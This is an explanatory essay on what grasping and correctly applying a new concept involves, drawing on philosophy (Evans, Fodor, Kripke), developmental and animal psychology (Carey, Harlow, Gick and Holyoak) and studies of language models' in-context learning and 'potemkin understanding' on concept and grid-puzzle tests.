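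Life can change a planet enough to be detected from space. In 1993, Quanta Magazine recounts, Carl Sagan and his colleagues tentatively concluded that there is life on Earth using only observations from a passing spacecraft. The light and radio waves that a planet emits or reflects can reveal life because organisms change the planet's chemistry. Its orbit, however, would be much the same if every organism died tomorrow. Frank and his colleagues are therefore making a claim about the network of living things that covers the planet, which in our case includes machines and institutions, rather than about the rock itself.

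A network of that kind could at least possibly use a new concept. In the 1970s, chemists worked out that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict those gases, and the concentration of some of them in the atmosphere later fell. Solving the problem required someone to form the concept of ozone depletion and others to apply it correctly to particular chemicals. We can describe this as people solving a problem together, or as a planet's technology beginning to regulate itself. To accept the second description, we need a reason to treat the whole network as a solver in addition to its members. The ozone case doesn't give us one, because individual chemists and negotiators understood the concept. A biosphere without such members is an even weaker candidate. It may keep conditions fit for life despite disturbances, but a thermostat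 also keeps conditions stable on a smaller scale.

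## What it takes to grasp a new concept

A student who can recite the definition of a prime number but has no idea how to work out whether 21 is prime has not grasped the concept. The criterion requires a general intelligence to grasp new concepts, so we need to know what this student is missing.

### Sorting, inferring and combining

The woman who learned about primes from a friend gained at least three abilities. She can sort numbers her friend never mentioned, for example rejecting 57 because it is 3 × 19. She can draw inferences, such as that doubling a prime never gives an odd number. She can also combine the new concept with others, to ask what the largest prime below 100 is or whether her house number is prime. A vending machine that rejects foreign coins can sort them, but it can't draw inferences about them or combine the concept of a foreign coin with other concepts.

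The philosopher Gareth Evans made the third ability a condition of having thoughts at all. *The generality of particular thought* states his generality constraint as follows. Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G or H, and that *b* or *c* is F. A person who can think about *n* things and *m* properties can therefore think *n* × *m* simple thoughts, and each new property she grasps adds *n* more. If the boy could think "7 is prime" but could not wonder whether 8 is prime, we would doubt that he was thinking about primes.

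The constraint is less plausible if it covers every combination of concepts. It is hard to say what someone would be thinking if she thought that Tuesday was prime. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for this strong version and defends a weaker one. A weak version is enough for the criterion. To answer the question about three odd primes in a row, the woman had to combine "prime" with "odd" and "multiple of 3", but not with "Tuesday".

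It is also unclear how far real minds satisfy the constraint. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought it was a psychological law that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports that some critics reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn greatly exaggerated how systematic human thought is. It also points out that one could build a neural network that can represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. So an experimenter who finds that a machine uses a concept correctly in one combination has to test others.

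### More than a memorised definition

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a more detailed account of what memorising leaves out. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason when given the conclusion. They can also do both in similar but not identical cases.

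Hills was writing about understanding why something is true, but her account extends to concepts, because someone who grasps a concept can usually say why a case falls under it. Suppose the boy has also memorised "9 is not prime because 3 divides it". Given either the reason or the conclusion, he can supply the other. But if his teacher tells him that 7 divides 91 and asks what follows, he can't answer. Hills's account separates understanding from memorisation mainly by including similar cases, since a memorised sentence can cover the original one.

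Many epistemologists conclude from accounts like this that understanding is a kind of know-how, like being able to swim. Sullivan replies in *Understanding* that it involves the ordinary cognitive abilities that come with knowing a fact, rather than practical skills. An examiner doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that someone who understands can construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions.

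Each of these abilities comes in degrees. The woman might easily tell which positive integers below 100 are prime but be unsure whether −7 is. We would still say she had grasped the concept well enough to solve the problem her friend set her.

### Fodor's puzzle

Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new concept. He assumed that the only workable account of concept learning is one in which the learner forms a hypothesis about what falls under the concept and tests it on examples. For example, an experimenter might show someone coloured shapes and tell her which of them belong to a secret category, "green or triangular". To learn the category, she must at some point test the hypothesis that its members are the things that are green or triangular. But she can't test this hypothesis without thinking of things as green or triangular, which requires already having the concept, so she did not get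 the concept by learning it.

Fodor used "innate" to mean "unlearned", so his conclusion is milder than it sounds. He agreed that newborns cannot think about carburettors and that people acquire the concept only after certain experiences. He denied only that they acquire it by learning.

This already removes much of the threat to the criterion, which requires a solver to grasp new concepts but does not specify how. If encountering a few carburettors reliably gives a person a concept she can use to mend an engine, she satisfies the criterion, even if Fodor is right that she didn't learn the concept. But the puzzle raises the question of how new a concept must be.

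### New combinations of old concepts

The obvious reply to Fodor is that people build new concepts by combining old ones. The woman already had the concepts of a whole number, division and "only", and her friend told her how to combine them. Fodor rejected this reply, saying that his argument applied equally to simple concepts like "green" and complex ones like "green or triangular".

To make this work for complex concepts, he has to say that someone who has the parts already has every combination of them. But there are far too many combinations for this to be true in any useful sense. Objects that differ in just ten yes-or-no properties, such as being green or having three corners, come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, a number with 309 digits. A child who understands the ten properties and the words "and", "or" and "not"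 could express any of these concepts, but she will think of only a tiny fraction in her life, and the ones she never thinks of don't help her solve anything.

On this reply, a concept is new to a solver if she has never put it together before. "Prime" was new to the woman in this sense, as are the concepts in most of the examples people use to defend the criterion. But the reply also implies that a solver's basic concepts limit what she can grasp. A mind whose only basic concepts were colours and shapes could keep combining them forever without arriving at "poisonous".

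Other philosophers dispute Fodor's premise that testing hypotheses is the only way to learn. Nicholas Shea argues that a neural network can acquire a concept by gradually adjusting its connections, without stating a hypothesis, and that this is genuine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute depends a lot on what counts as learning. We are less inclined to call it learning if acquiring a concept is more like catching a cold than weighing evidence.

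### How children come to understand "seven"

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children acquire concepts they could not have expressed with any combination of the concepts they already had. Her claim is bolder than the view that people form new concepts by combining old ones. Her main example is number.

Babies seem to start with two systems for dealing with quantity, neither of which can represent exactly seven. One keeps track of individual objects, up to about three. In one experiment, babies of ten to twelve months watched an experimenter put crackers into two containers, one at a time. They usually crawled to the container with more when the choice was between one and two or between two and three. They chose at random between two and four, apparently because four were too many to keep track of. The other system roughly estimates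 larger quantities. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12.

Many children can recite the numbers up to ten by about age two, but the words mean little to them at first. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed this by asking children to hand over a certain number of toys. A child at the first stage gives one toy when asked for one and a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later she also gets "two" right, and later "three". Then, often at around three and a half, she abruptly becomes able to hand over larger numbers, such as five or seven, by counting out the toys.

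Carey calls the process behind this change bootstrapping. The child first learns the list of number words as placeholders, which have an order but almost no meaning. Meanwhile, she learns what "one", "two" and "three" mean separately, by matching each word to a small group of objects that she can keep in mind. Eventually she notices that moving from "one" to "two" or from "two" to "three" in the list goes with adding one object to the group. She concludes that this holds for the whole list, so "seven" means one more than "six", even though she cannot keep seven objects in mind at once.

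Fodor and the philosopher Georges Rey objected that this account is circular. To conclude that each word means one more than the last, the child must be able to think "one more than the last", which seems to contain the idea of number she is supposed to acquire. Carey and the philosopher Jacob Beck have replied. A defender can say that the child begins only with the ideas of the next word in a list and of another object in a small group. Neither idea is the concept of seven, and the child connects them through a list she memorised before she understood it.

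Even if the account is not circular, it may credit children with too much too soon. Lance Rips and his colleagues pointed out that what a child has seen of "one", "two" and "three" also fits other number systems, including a system that eventually loops back to the start. In a 2012 study, Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who could count out a set on request did not yet know that adding one object to a box makes the total exactly the next number in the count. So the abrupt change may be that children master a counting procedure, with the full concept following more slowly.

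If Carey is right, some concepts are new in a stronger sense than "prime" was, because the learner's earlier concepts could not express them. It would be unreasonable to require a general intelligence to acquire such concepts on demand, since children take more than a year to learn the first few numbers, and they rely on a list that their culture invented. The criterion is easier to apply if "new" is meant in the weaker sense, but a mind that could never extend its basic stock of concepts would be limited in a way that humans apparently are not.

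### Learning a letter from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, published in 2015 by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, presents a computer model that shows how a learner can build a concept out of parts. People often need to see an unfamiliar letter only once to recognise it in someone else's handwriting, whereas the neural networks of the time usually needed many examples. The model treats each letter as a small program for drawing it.

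These programs are built from pen movements. Each program specifies how many strokes a letter has, which simpler movements make up each stroke, and how the strokes relate to one another, for example that one starts where the previous one ended. Before the test, the model learned which movements and relations are common from drawings of letters in 30 alphabets. This gave it a prior, meaning information it had before it was shown the new letter.

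When the model sees a new letter, it looks for programs that are likely to have produced it, using Bayes' rule:

P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

The first factor on the right favours programs that would draw something close to the image, and the second favours programs made of common movements in common arrangements. A program with forty tiny strokes might reproduce every wobble in the ink, but it would score badly on the second factor because people don't write like that. The model keeps the few best programs. To decide whether another image shows the same letter, it calculates how well those programs could have drawn that image, allowing for the normal variation between people's handwriting.

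In the main test, people and the model each saw a single example of a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same letter among 20 characters, all in another person's handwriting. Random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time and the model 3.3 per cent. A neural network designed for this kind of comparison was wrong 8 per cent of the time, and a more ordinary one 13.5 per cent.

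The researchers also asked people and the model to draw new examples of a letter after seeing it once. Judges who tried to identify the model's drawings were right 52 per cent of the time on average, and only 3 of the 48 did reliably better than chance. The model could also break a letter into strokes and invent new letters in the style of an alphabet. These abilities go beyond sorting and come closer to the flexible use that Evans and Hills describe.

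The model's success depended heavily on its prior. It already represented letters as combinations of pen strokes, so for each new letter it only had to find the right combination. In Fodor's terms, it could already express every letter it would ever learn. It had no representation of what letters are for, and could not have inferred that two of them stand for similar sounds. Neural networks later did better at the sorting task when trained on more alphabets, but in a 2019 review Lake and his colleagues found much less progress on the other tasks. The 2015 model still clearly shows that one example can be enough for a learner that has the right parts.

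### Harlow's monkeys

Just as the model picked up the letters in words without being told about them, some animals seem to pick up general rules without language. The best-known evidence comes from the American psychologist Harry Harlow, who reported in 1949 that monkeys could "learn to learn". Thomas (2017), in *"Learning to Learn" in the 1940s*, notes that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had already described the idea in 1942, though he doubted that anyone could study it properly by experiment.

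Harlow gave eight rhesus monkeys a series of 344 problems. In each problem, a monkey saw two objects, such as a handkerchief and a small pillow, one of which covered a piece of food. The food stayed under the same object for several trials, while the objects swapped places at random. Then the experimenter brought out two new objects for the next problem. On the first trial of each problem, the monkey could only guess. On the second, it could find the food by choosing the same object again if the guess had been right and the other object if it had been wrong. Psychologists call this strategy "win-stay, lose-shift".

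*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that in the first 8 problems, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In the last 112 problems they were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Some of them eventually solved 20 to 30 problems in a row without a mistake after the first guess. Since every pair of objects was new, they could not have done this by remembering earlier answers. Harlow called what they had acquired a "learning set". Children he tested on a similar task improved in much the same way, but faster.

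Thomas (2012), in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, argues that two simple associations would be enough to explain the monkeys' performance, without a rule about winning and losing or a concept such as "the object that hides the food". If the monkey picks object A and finds food, it associates A with food. If it picks B and finds nothing, it can still come to associate A with food. With long practice, it may get better at forming and remembering such associations.

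Thomas would accept that an animal has a concept only if it responds correctly to new examples on the first trial. He and his colleagues applied this test to rats, using smells because rats see poorly. Each problem offered three smells, two of them the same, and the reward was always with the odd one out. All four rats performed at chance on the first trial with a new set, but they averaged 76 per cent on the second. They had learned to use the outcome of their first choice without grasping that the odd smell was always correct.

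This shows that an animal can form a learning set without the relevant concept, but not that Harlow's monkeys lacked a rule, because no rule could have helped them on the first trial of his problems. A fairer test is whether an animal can transfer what it has learned to a different task with the same solution. Medin reviewed studies in which the rewarded object changed partway through a problem, but "win-stay, lose-shift" was still the best strategy. Practice on one kind of problem helped monkeys with the other, though the transfer was far from complete. Chimpanzees that had practised such reversals, however, immediately transferred the strategy to new objects.

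Medin therefore suggested that a monkey learns "what to expect" rather than how to learn. On his account, rewards for choosing earlier objects make the monkey expect food from new objects that resemble them. This expectation does not indicate which of the two new objects to choose, but it draws the monkey's attention to the objects and away from their positions. A small difference in expected reward is then enough to determine which object it chooses.

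Torsell and Barrett, in *Learning How to Learn by Self-Tuning Reinforcement*, show how little machinery such an improvement might need. Their imaginary monkey makes decisions by drawing balls from urns. One urn determines whether it attends to the objects or to their positions. If it attends to the objects, a second urn determines which one it picks, with probability

p(k) = q(k) / [q(1) + q(2)]

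where q(k) is the number of balls for object k. This second urn starts each problem with one ball for each object. A success adds balls of the kind that the monkey drew, and a failure removes some. If a success adds only a quarter of a ball, the monkey will pick the same object next time with probability 1.25/2.25, or about 56 per cent. If it adds ten balls, the probability is 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

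Torsell and Barrett let these amounts grow from one problem to the next, so the monkey gradually changes from a slow learner into one that nearly always stays after a win and shifts after a loss. The first urn keeps its contents between problems, so the monkey also learns to attend to objects. In a second model, rewards and punishments themselves adjust its tendencies to stay and shift. Torsell and Barrett do not claim to know that real monkeys work this way, but the models make it hard to treat Harlow's curves as proof of abstract thought. Harlow's monkeys did learn, without language, a way of behaving that works on indefinitely many new problems. His experiment does not show whether they could also draw inferences from it or combine it with anything else.

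### Invented concepts in a prompt

Language models pick up new concepts differently from children and monkeys. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and these normally stay fixed once people start using it. Yet when a user defines an invented word, the model will often use it correctly straight away. AI researchers call this in-context learning. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3 included examples in which the model, given definitions of made-up words, wrote plausible sentences using them.

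Using a newly defined word in a plausible sentence is weak evidence that a model has grasped a new concept. If the definition says that the word means a small furry animal, the model can treat it as another name for something like a squirrel. A harder test gives familiar words a structure that they never had in training. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park et al., 2025) placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", on an imaginary four-by-four grid, and gave a model a long list in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. As the list grew, the model got better at naming a neighbour of the last word. Its internal representations of the words also shifted into an arrangement resembling the grid, although nobody had described the grid to it.

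*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), by Michael Lepori and his colleagues, followed up this work. It found that open models often failed at simple tasks that depended on the new structure, even when their internal states encoded it. The commercial reasoning models it tested were also unreliable. By Hills's standards, these models had part of what it takes to grasp the structure, but they could not yet reliably draw the right conclusions from it.

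Explanations in ordinary prose may also help a model less than they appear to. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the internet. Earlier work had shown that a model could translate it to some extent after reading a grammar book in its prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025), Seth Aycock and his colleagues separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. A person reading the book would expect to gain something from the explanations, though she might also find the examples more useful.

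*CL-bench* (2026) covers a wider range of material. It tests models on 500 contexts written to include information that a model needs and is unlikely to have seen in training, such as invented systems of rules. The ten models in the original study solved 17 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best solved 24 per cent. The scoring was strict, because each task had about 17 requirements on average and a model had to meet them all. A model could therefore fail a task by missing one detail in a long document, even if it had grasped the concept. Stronger models have also appeared since the study.

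Some researchers suspect that in-context learning is really retrieval, in which the prompt only cues the model to recall something from training. This is probably true of the furry animal, but it is less convincing where the material is arbitrary. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yukang Yang et al., 2025) examines how a model continues sequences of meaningless syllables that follow a rule, such as "the third repeats the first". It found that some parts of the network turn each syllable into something like a variable that represents its role. Other parts predict which role comes next, and a third group looks up the syllable that fills it. This last step is retrieval, but the syllable comes from the prompt rather than from training.

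Over hundreds of problems, Harlow's monkeys slowly acquired a way of solving each new one quickly. Similarly, a language model's slow training produces a system that can adapt quickly to what is in its prompt. But the monkey's brain presumably changes when it finds the food, whereas the model's weights do not change when it reads a definition. If learning requires a lasting change in the learner, the model has not learned the new concept, since it loses the concept once the text is no longer available. Still, the woman who heard about primes would have grasped the concept even if she had forgotten it the next morning.

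A model can grasp a new concept yet solve a problem about it with a method recalled from training. Suppose a number is called "brindled" if its digits add up to a multiple of 5, so that 19 and 23 are brindled and 7 is not. Because the term is invented, a model that sorts numbers correctly by this definition cannot be recalling what "brindled" means. A harder problem is whether two consecutive numbers can both be brindled. They can, as 49,999 and 50,000 show, although small cases suggest otherwise because adding 1 to a number usually adds 1 to the sum of its digits. When a number ends in exactly four nines, adding 1 turns them all to zeros and lowers the sum by 35. Similar puzzles about multiples of 7 already exist, and a model that met one in training may reuse its method here.

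## What counts as applying a concept correctly

Suppose a pupil hears the definition of "brindled" but thinks that a number's digits must add up to 5, 10 or 15, rather than to any multiple of 5. Her teacher could test her on every number from 1 to 298 without finding a mistake, even though she had not grasped the concept. She would first go wrong at 299, whose digits add up to 20.

The criterion requires a solver to apply a concept correctly, but an examiner can check only a limited number of answers. We therefore need to know what those answers can show, and how many mistakes a solver can make before we should say it lacks the concept.

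### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem in *Philosophical Investigations*. Philosophers mostly discuss it in the form that Saul Kripke gave it in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that this is wrong, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus":

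x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quus. Under either operation, 20 and 30 give 50, and even 56 and 56 give 112. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she wants to keep using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is "absolutely wild". But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic challenges her to name it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic even lets her have a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind. If she still can't find the fact, he concludes that there isn't one. The same argument would then apply to what she means today and to every other word. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and according to the encyclopedia's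 *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he did not endorse it.

She might answer that she learned a method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts them all. The sceptic will reply that her past use of "count" also fits more than one rule, including one that gives 5 whenever either of the original heaps has 57 marbles or more. Any further instruction she offers to explain "count" will have the same weakness.

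A more popular reply appeals to her dispositions. If someone had asked her yesterday for 68 + 57, she would have said 125, and that is why she meant plus. Kripke has two main objections. First, some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If his dispositions settle what he means, he means an operation for which 115 is the right answer, so he cannot be making a mistake.

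Defenders of dispositions can say that what counts is how he would answer if he had unlimited time and checked his work. Critics reply that we can't say what checking his work properly would involve unless we already know that he means addition. Other philosophers hold that meaning addition is a basic fact about a person, which we can't explain in terms of anything else. This view avoids the objections but leaves it rather mysterious how a finite mind can be in a state that settles infinitely many answers.

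The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein does not require a fact about a speaker that determines what she means by a word. Instead, we say that a child means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough for us to rely on her sums. This describes fairly well how teachers decide, but it makes it hard to say how a whole community could be wrong.

Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke objects that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. It is still reasonable for an examiner to prefer the simpler hypothesis, because she assumes that there is a fact about the solver and only wants to know which hypothesis is more likely.

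The sceptic's argument applies to people and machines alike, so nobody can use it to deny that machines grasp concepts while accepting that people do. It does show that no set of correct answers can prove that a person or machine has grasped a concept. An examiner needs to know which misunderstandings are likely and choose questions on which they would lead to different answers.

### Why exams work on people

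A ten-question exam on primes leaves infinitely many numbers unchecked, yet a student who answers all ten questions correctly has usually understood. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain this by pointing out that people misunderstand any given concept in only a few ways. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible use of it as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually arrive at. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

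f in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f\*

A person can answer all the questions in S correctly only by understanding the concept. If people only ever misunderstood "prime" as "odd", the single question "Is 9 prime?" would be a keystone. The question "Is 7 prime?" would be useless, because the answer is yes under both interpretations.

A language model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, so it could answer the keystone questions correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They conclude that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model is prone to the same misunderstandings as people. A model that scores 95 per cent on one sample of exam questions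 should still do about as well on another sample of the same kind, but we can't assume that it can do the other things that a student with that score can do.

To see how often this happens, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could also use it, by asking it to judge whether examples fell under the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not qualify.

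The models failed about 40 per cent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. They misjudged examples a little over a quarter of the time. The published failure rate for judging is 0.55, but on a scale where random guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

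Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and later asked them in a separate conversation whether it fell under the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and then grade the answers. The grades did not match the expected grade about 31 per cent of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average. The researchers treat this as a minimum rate of misunderstanding, because a model may also mark its own wrong answers as correct. But the figure is hard to interpret, because a model can misgrade an answer through an arithmetic mistake unrelated to the concept.

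A definition may be too easy a keystone, just as reciting the quadratic formula doesn't show that a student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter keystones that also required correct judgments about several examples. Models that passed these did only modestly better on ten further questions.

People might also fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they say no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how people perform. This is a serious gap because their argument depends on a difference between models and people. Many students can recite a definition that they can't use, so the difference may be smaller than it appears from the figures. Some of the failures may also have other causes, since a writer can know exactly what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables.

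### Right answers from other rules

Researchers can also ask what rule led to a correct answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three reasoning models to state their rule along with their answer, and compared the results with those of people in an earlier study.

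OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77 per cent of the puzzles when it received the grids as tables of digits, with one digit for each colour. People, who saw pictures, solved 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended. The figure was about 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7 per cent for people.

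In one puzzle, the intended rule was to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This also fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

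These are real cases of the problem that Kripke described, and much less contrived than quus. The designers chose the digits arbitrarily to stand for colours, but a solver that sees only digits has little reason to ignore their order. A person given the same tables might also use their order, but nobody has tested this. The human figure is also uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules behind roughly 19 per cent of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the human total would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the gap could be much smaller than it looks.

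A stated rule may also not accurately reflect what a model did. Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the stated rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined. But when they ran a sample of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases. The percentages therefore describe how the models tend to behave, rather than a fixed method that each one uses.

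When the researchers showed the models pictures, the pattern reversed. With programming tools, o3 solved only 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. Gemini solved 6 per cent and stated the intended rule for 24 per cent. In these cases the models could often describe the change but not carry it out, partly because they had trouble working out the grid's size. A score based only on answers can therefore understate a solver's grasp of concepts as well as overstate it.

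Beger and colleagues are careful not to call the unintended rules incorrect if they fit all the examples. If a teacher defines "brindled" in a way that includes 299, then 299 is brindled, whatever the pupil thought. But many possible rules can fit a puzzle with only three examples, and the solver has to guess which one the designer had in mind, because that is the one counted as correct. People are good at this partly because they find the same rules natural as the designers do. A solver that guesses differently may be worse at understanding people but no worse at applying concepts.

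### Using one rule in several ways

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gave a harder version of the test to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used 400 grid puzzles from the older collection on which ConceptARC is modelled. For each puzzle, besides giving the usual answer, the model had to write a program that carried out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

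On the usual test, the three models named above solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles. But the five models passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the figure fell to between 1 and 8 per cent. Models' answers also often contradicted a rule that the models had already written correctly as a program.

Passing all five tests is demanding, since a solver that passed each one 85 per cent of the time, with its failures spread at random, would pass all five only about 44 per cent of the time. Most of the models were also running at low reasoning effort. Although members of the research team checked that people could solve the new puzzles, nobody measured how often people pass all five tests. But random failures do not explain the contradictions, because a model that has written a correct program for a rule has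 all the information it needs to judge an example.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested consistency more directly by generating 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to solve instead of the usual few. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model they tried, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. Faulty puzzles probably don't explain the gap, because the models between them solved all ten grids in 69 per cent of the puzzles.

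Qwen3.5-27B solved 63 per cent of the grids. It solved all ten grids in far more puzzles than the roughly 1 per cent expected if its successes had been spread at random. So it seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly correct rule, or none, for others. It may have failed partly because three examples fit too many possible rules. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on these puzzles. With three examples of each, it solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles, and with 24 examples it did so in 58 per cent.

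Mondorf and colleagues found some evidence that the models represent more than surface patterns. Qwen3.5-27B tended to represent puzzles similarly when they required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even if the grids looked different. They have not shown that the model uses these similarities to reach its answers. A model can encode a structure and still fail to act on it, as with the invented grid of words in the previous section.

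### The general and the tumour

People also often fail to use what they have understood. The best-known demonstration, *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

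Before seeing this problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. In the first experiment, all ten students who read the story and were told to use it found the solution with the rays, while none of the ten who had not read it did. In a larger experiment the figures were 76 per cent and 8 per cent.

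Gick and Holyoak then made the connection less obvious. Students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they believed was a memory test, then tried to solve the tumour problem. Experimenters told twelve students that one of the stories might contain a hint, and eleven of them found the solution. Only three of the other fifteen found it, and two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

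Removing the irrelevant stories helped somewhat. In the last experiment, 41 per cent of the students who read only the fortress story solved the problem without a hint. Others read the story after working on the problem for ten minutes, and 35 per cent of them then solved it. After a hint, the total for both groups rose to 76 per cent. So roughly a third of the students could use the story but did not until they were told to.

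Many students who worked out a solution themselves still did not apply it to a similar problem. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students how the general could capture the fortress, and 22 thought of dividing the army. They all knew that this problem might help with the next one, but only 9 of those 22 went on to divide the rays.

Later studies broadly agree. *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a textbook chapter, reports that in Gick and Holyoak's experiments of 1980 and 1983, 10 per cent of people solved the problem unaided, 30 per cent after reading the story, and 75 to 92 per cent after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 study in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that without a hint, people who had read the story did no better than people who had not. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people connect two problems much less often when the problems come from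 different fields and look unlike each other.

People do not always fail in this way. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people used helpful clues given to them after they got stuck on a problem, even though they weren't told the clues were relevant. Gick and Holyoak had found no such benefit when they presented the fortress story partway through the problem, so the result may depend on the kind of problem or clue.

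### A standard that people can meet

The criterion should allow an examiner to tell the solver that a concept is relevant. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students did not use the general's plan without being told it was relevant, but they could recall it, and most could use it once told. It would be odd to conclude that they had not understood it. The woman who learned about primes had the same help, because her friend's question was about primes.

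The hint must leave the solver to work out how the concept applies. "One of the stories may help" is acceptable, because the student still has to find the right story and work out what corresponds to the army. "Use several weak rays" would give away the answer. We can also expect a solver to use a concept without prompting when a new case closely resembles the ones it learned from, as people usually do. If it needed a hint even then, someone else would always have to do part of the thinking.

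The criterion also cannot require perfect accuracy. Many people who understand primes will say that 91 is prime, because it is odd and not obviously divisible by anything, but they take it back when shown that it is 7 × 13. The pupil who misunderstood "brindled" would not take back her answer about 299 if someone pointed out that its digits add up to 20, because she would give that as her reason for saying it wasn't brindled. The examiner can tell a slip from a misunderstanding by asking for reasons and seeing what the solver accepts as a correction.

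By this test, GPT-4o's failed rhyme was a slip, because GPT-4o recognised the mistake when asked. But a student who understood rhyme would seldom hand in such a poem. If 40 per cent of her attempts failed this way, we would doubt that she could apply the concept, even if she could spot every error afterwards. How many slips are too many depends on the task. The fairest limit is the rate at which people who understand the concept make them, given the same task and information.

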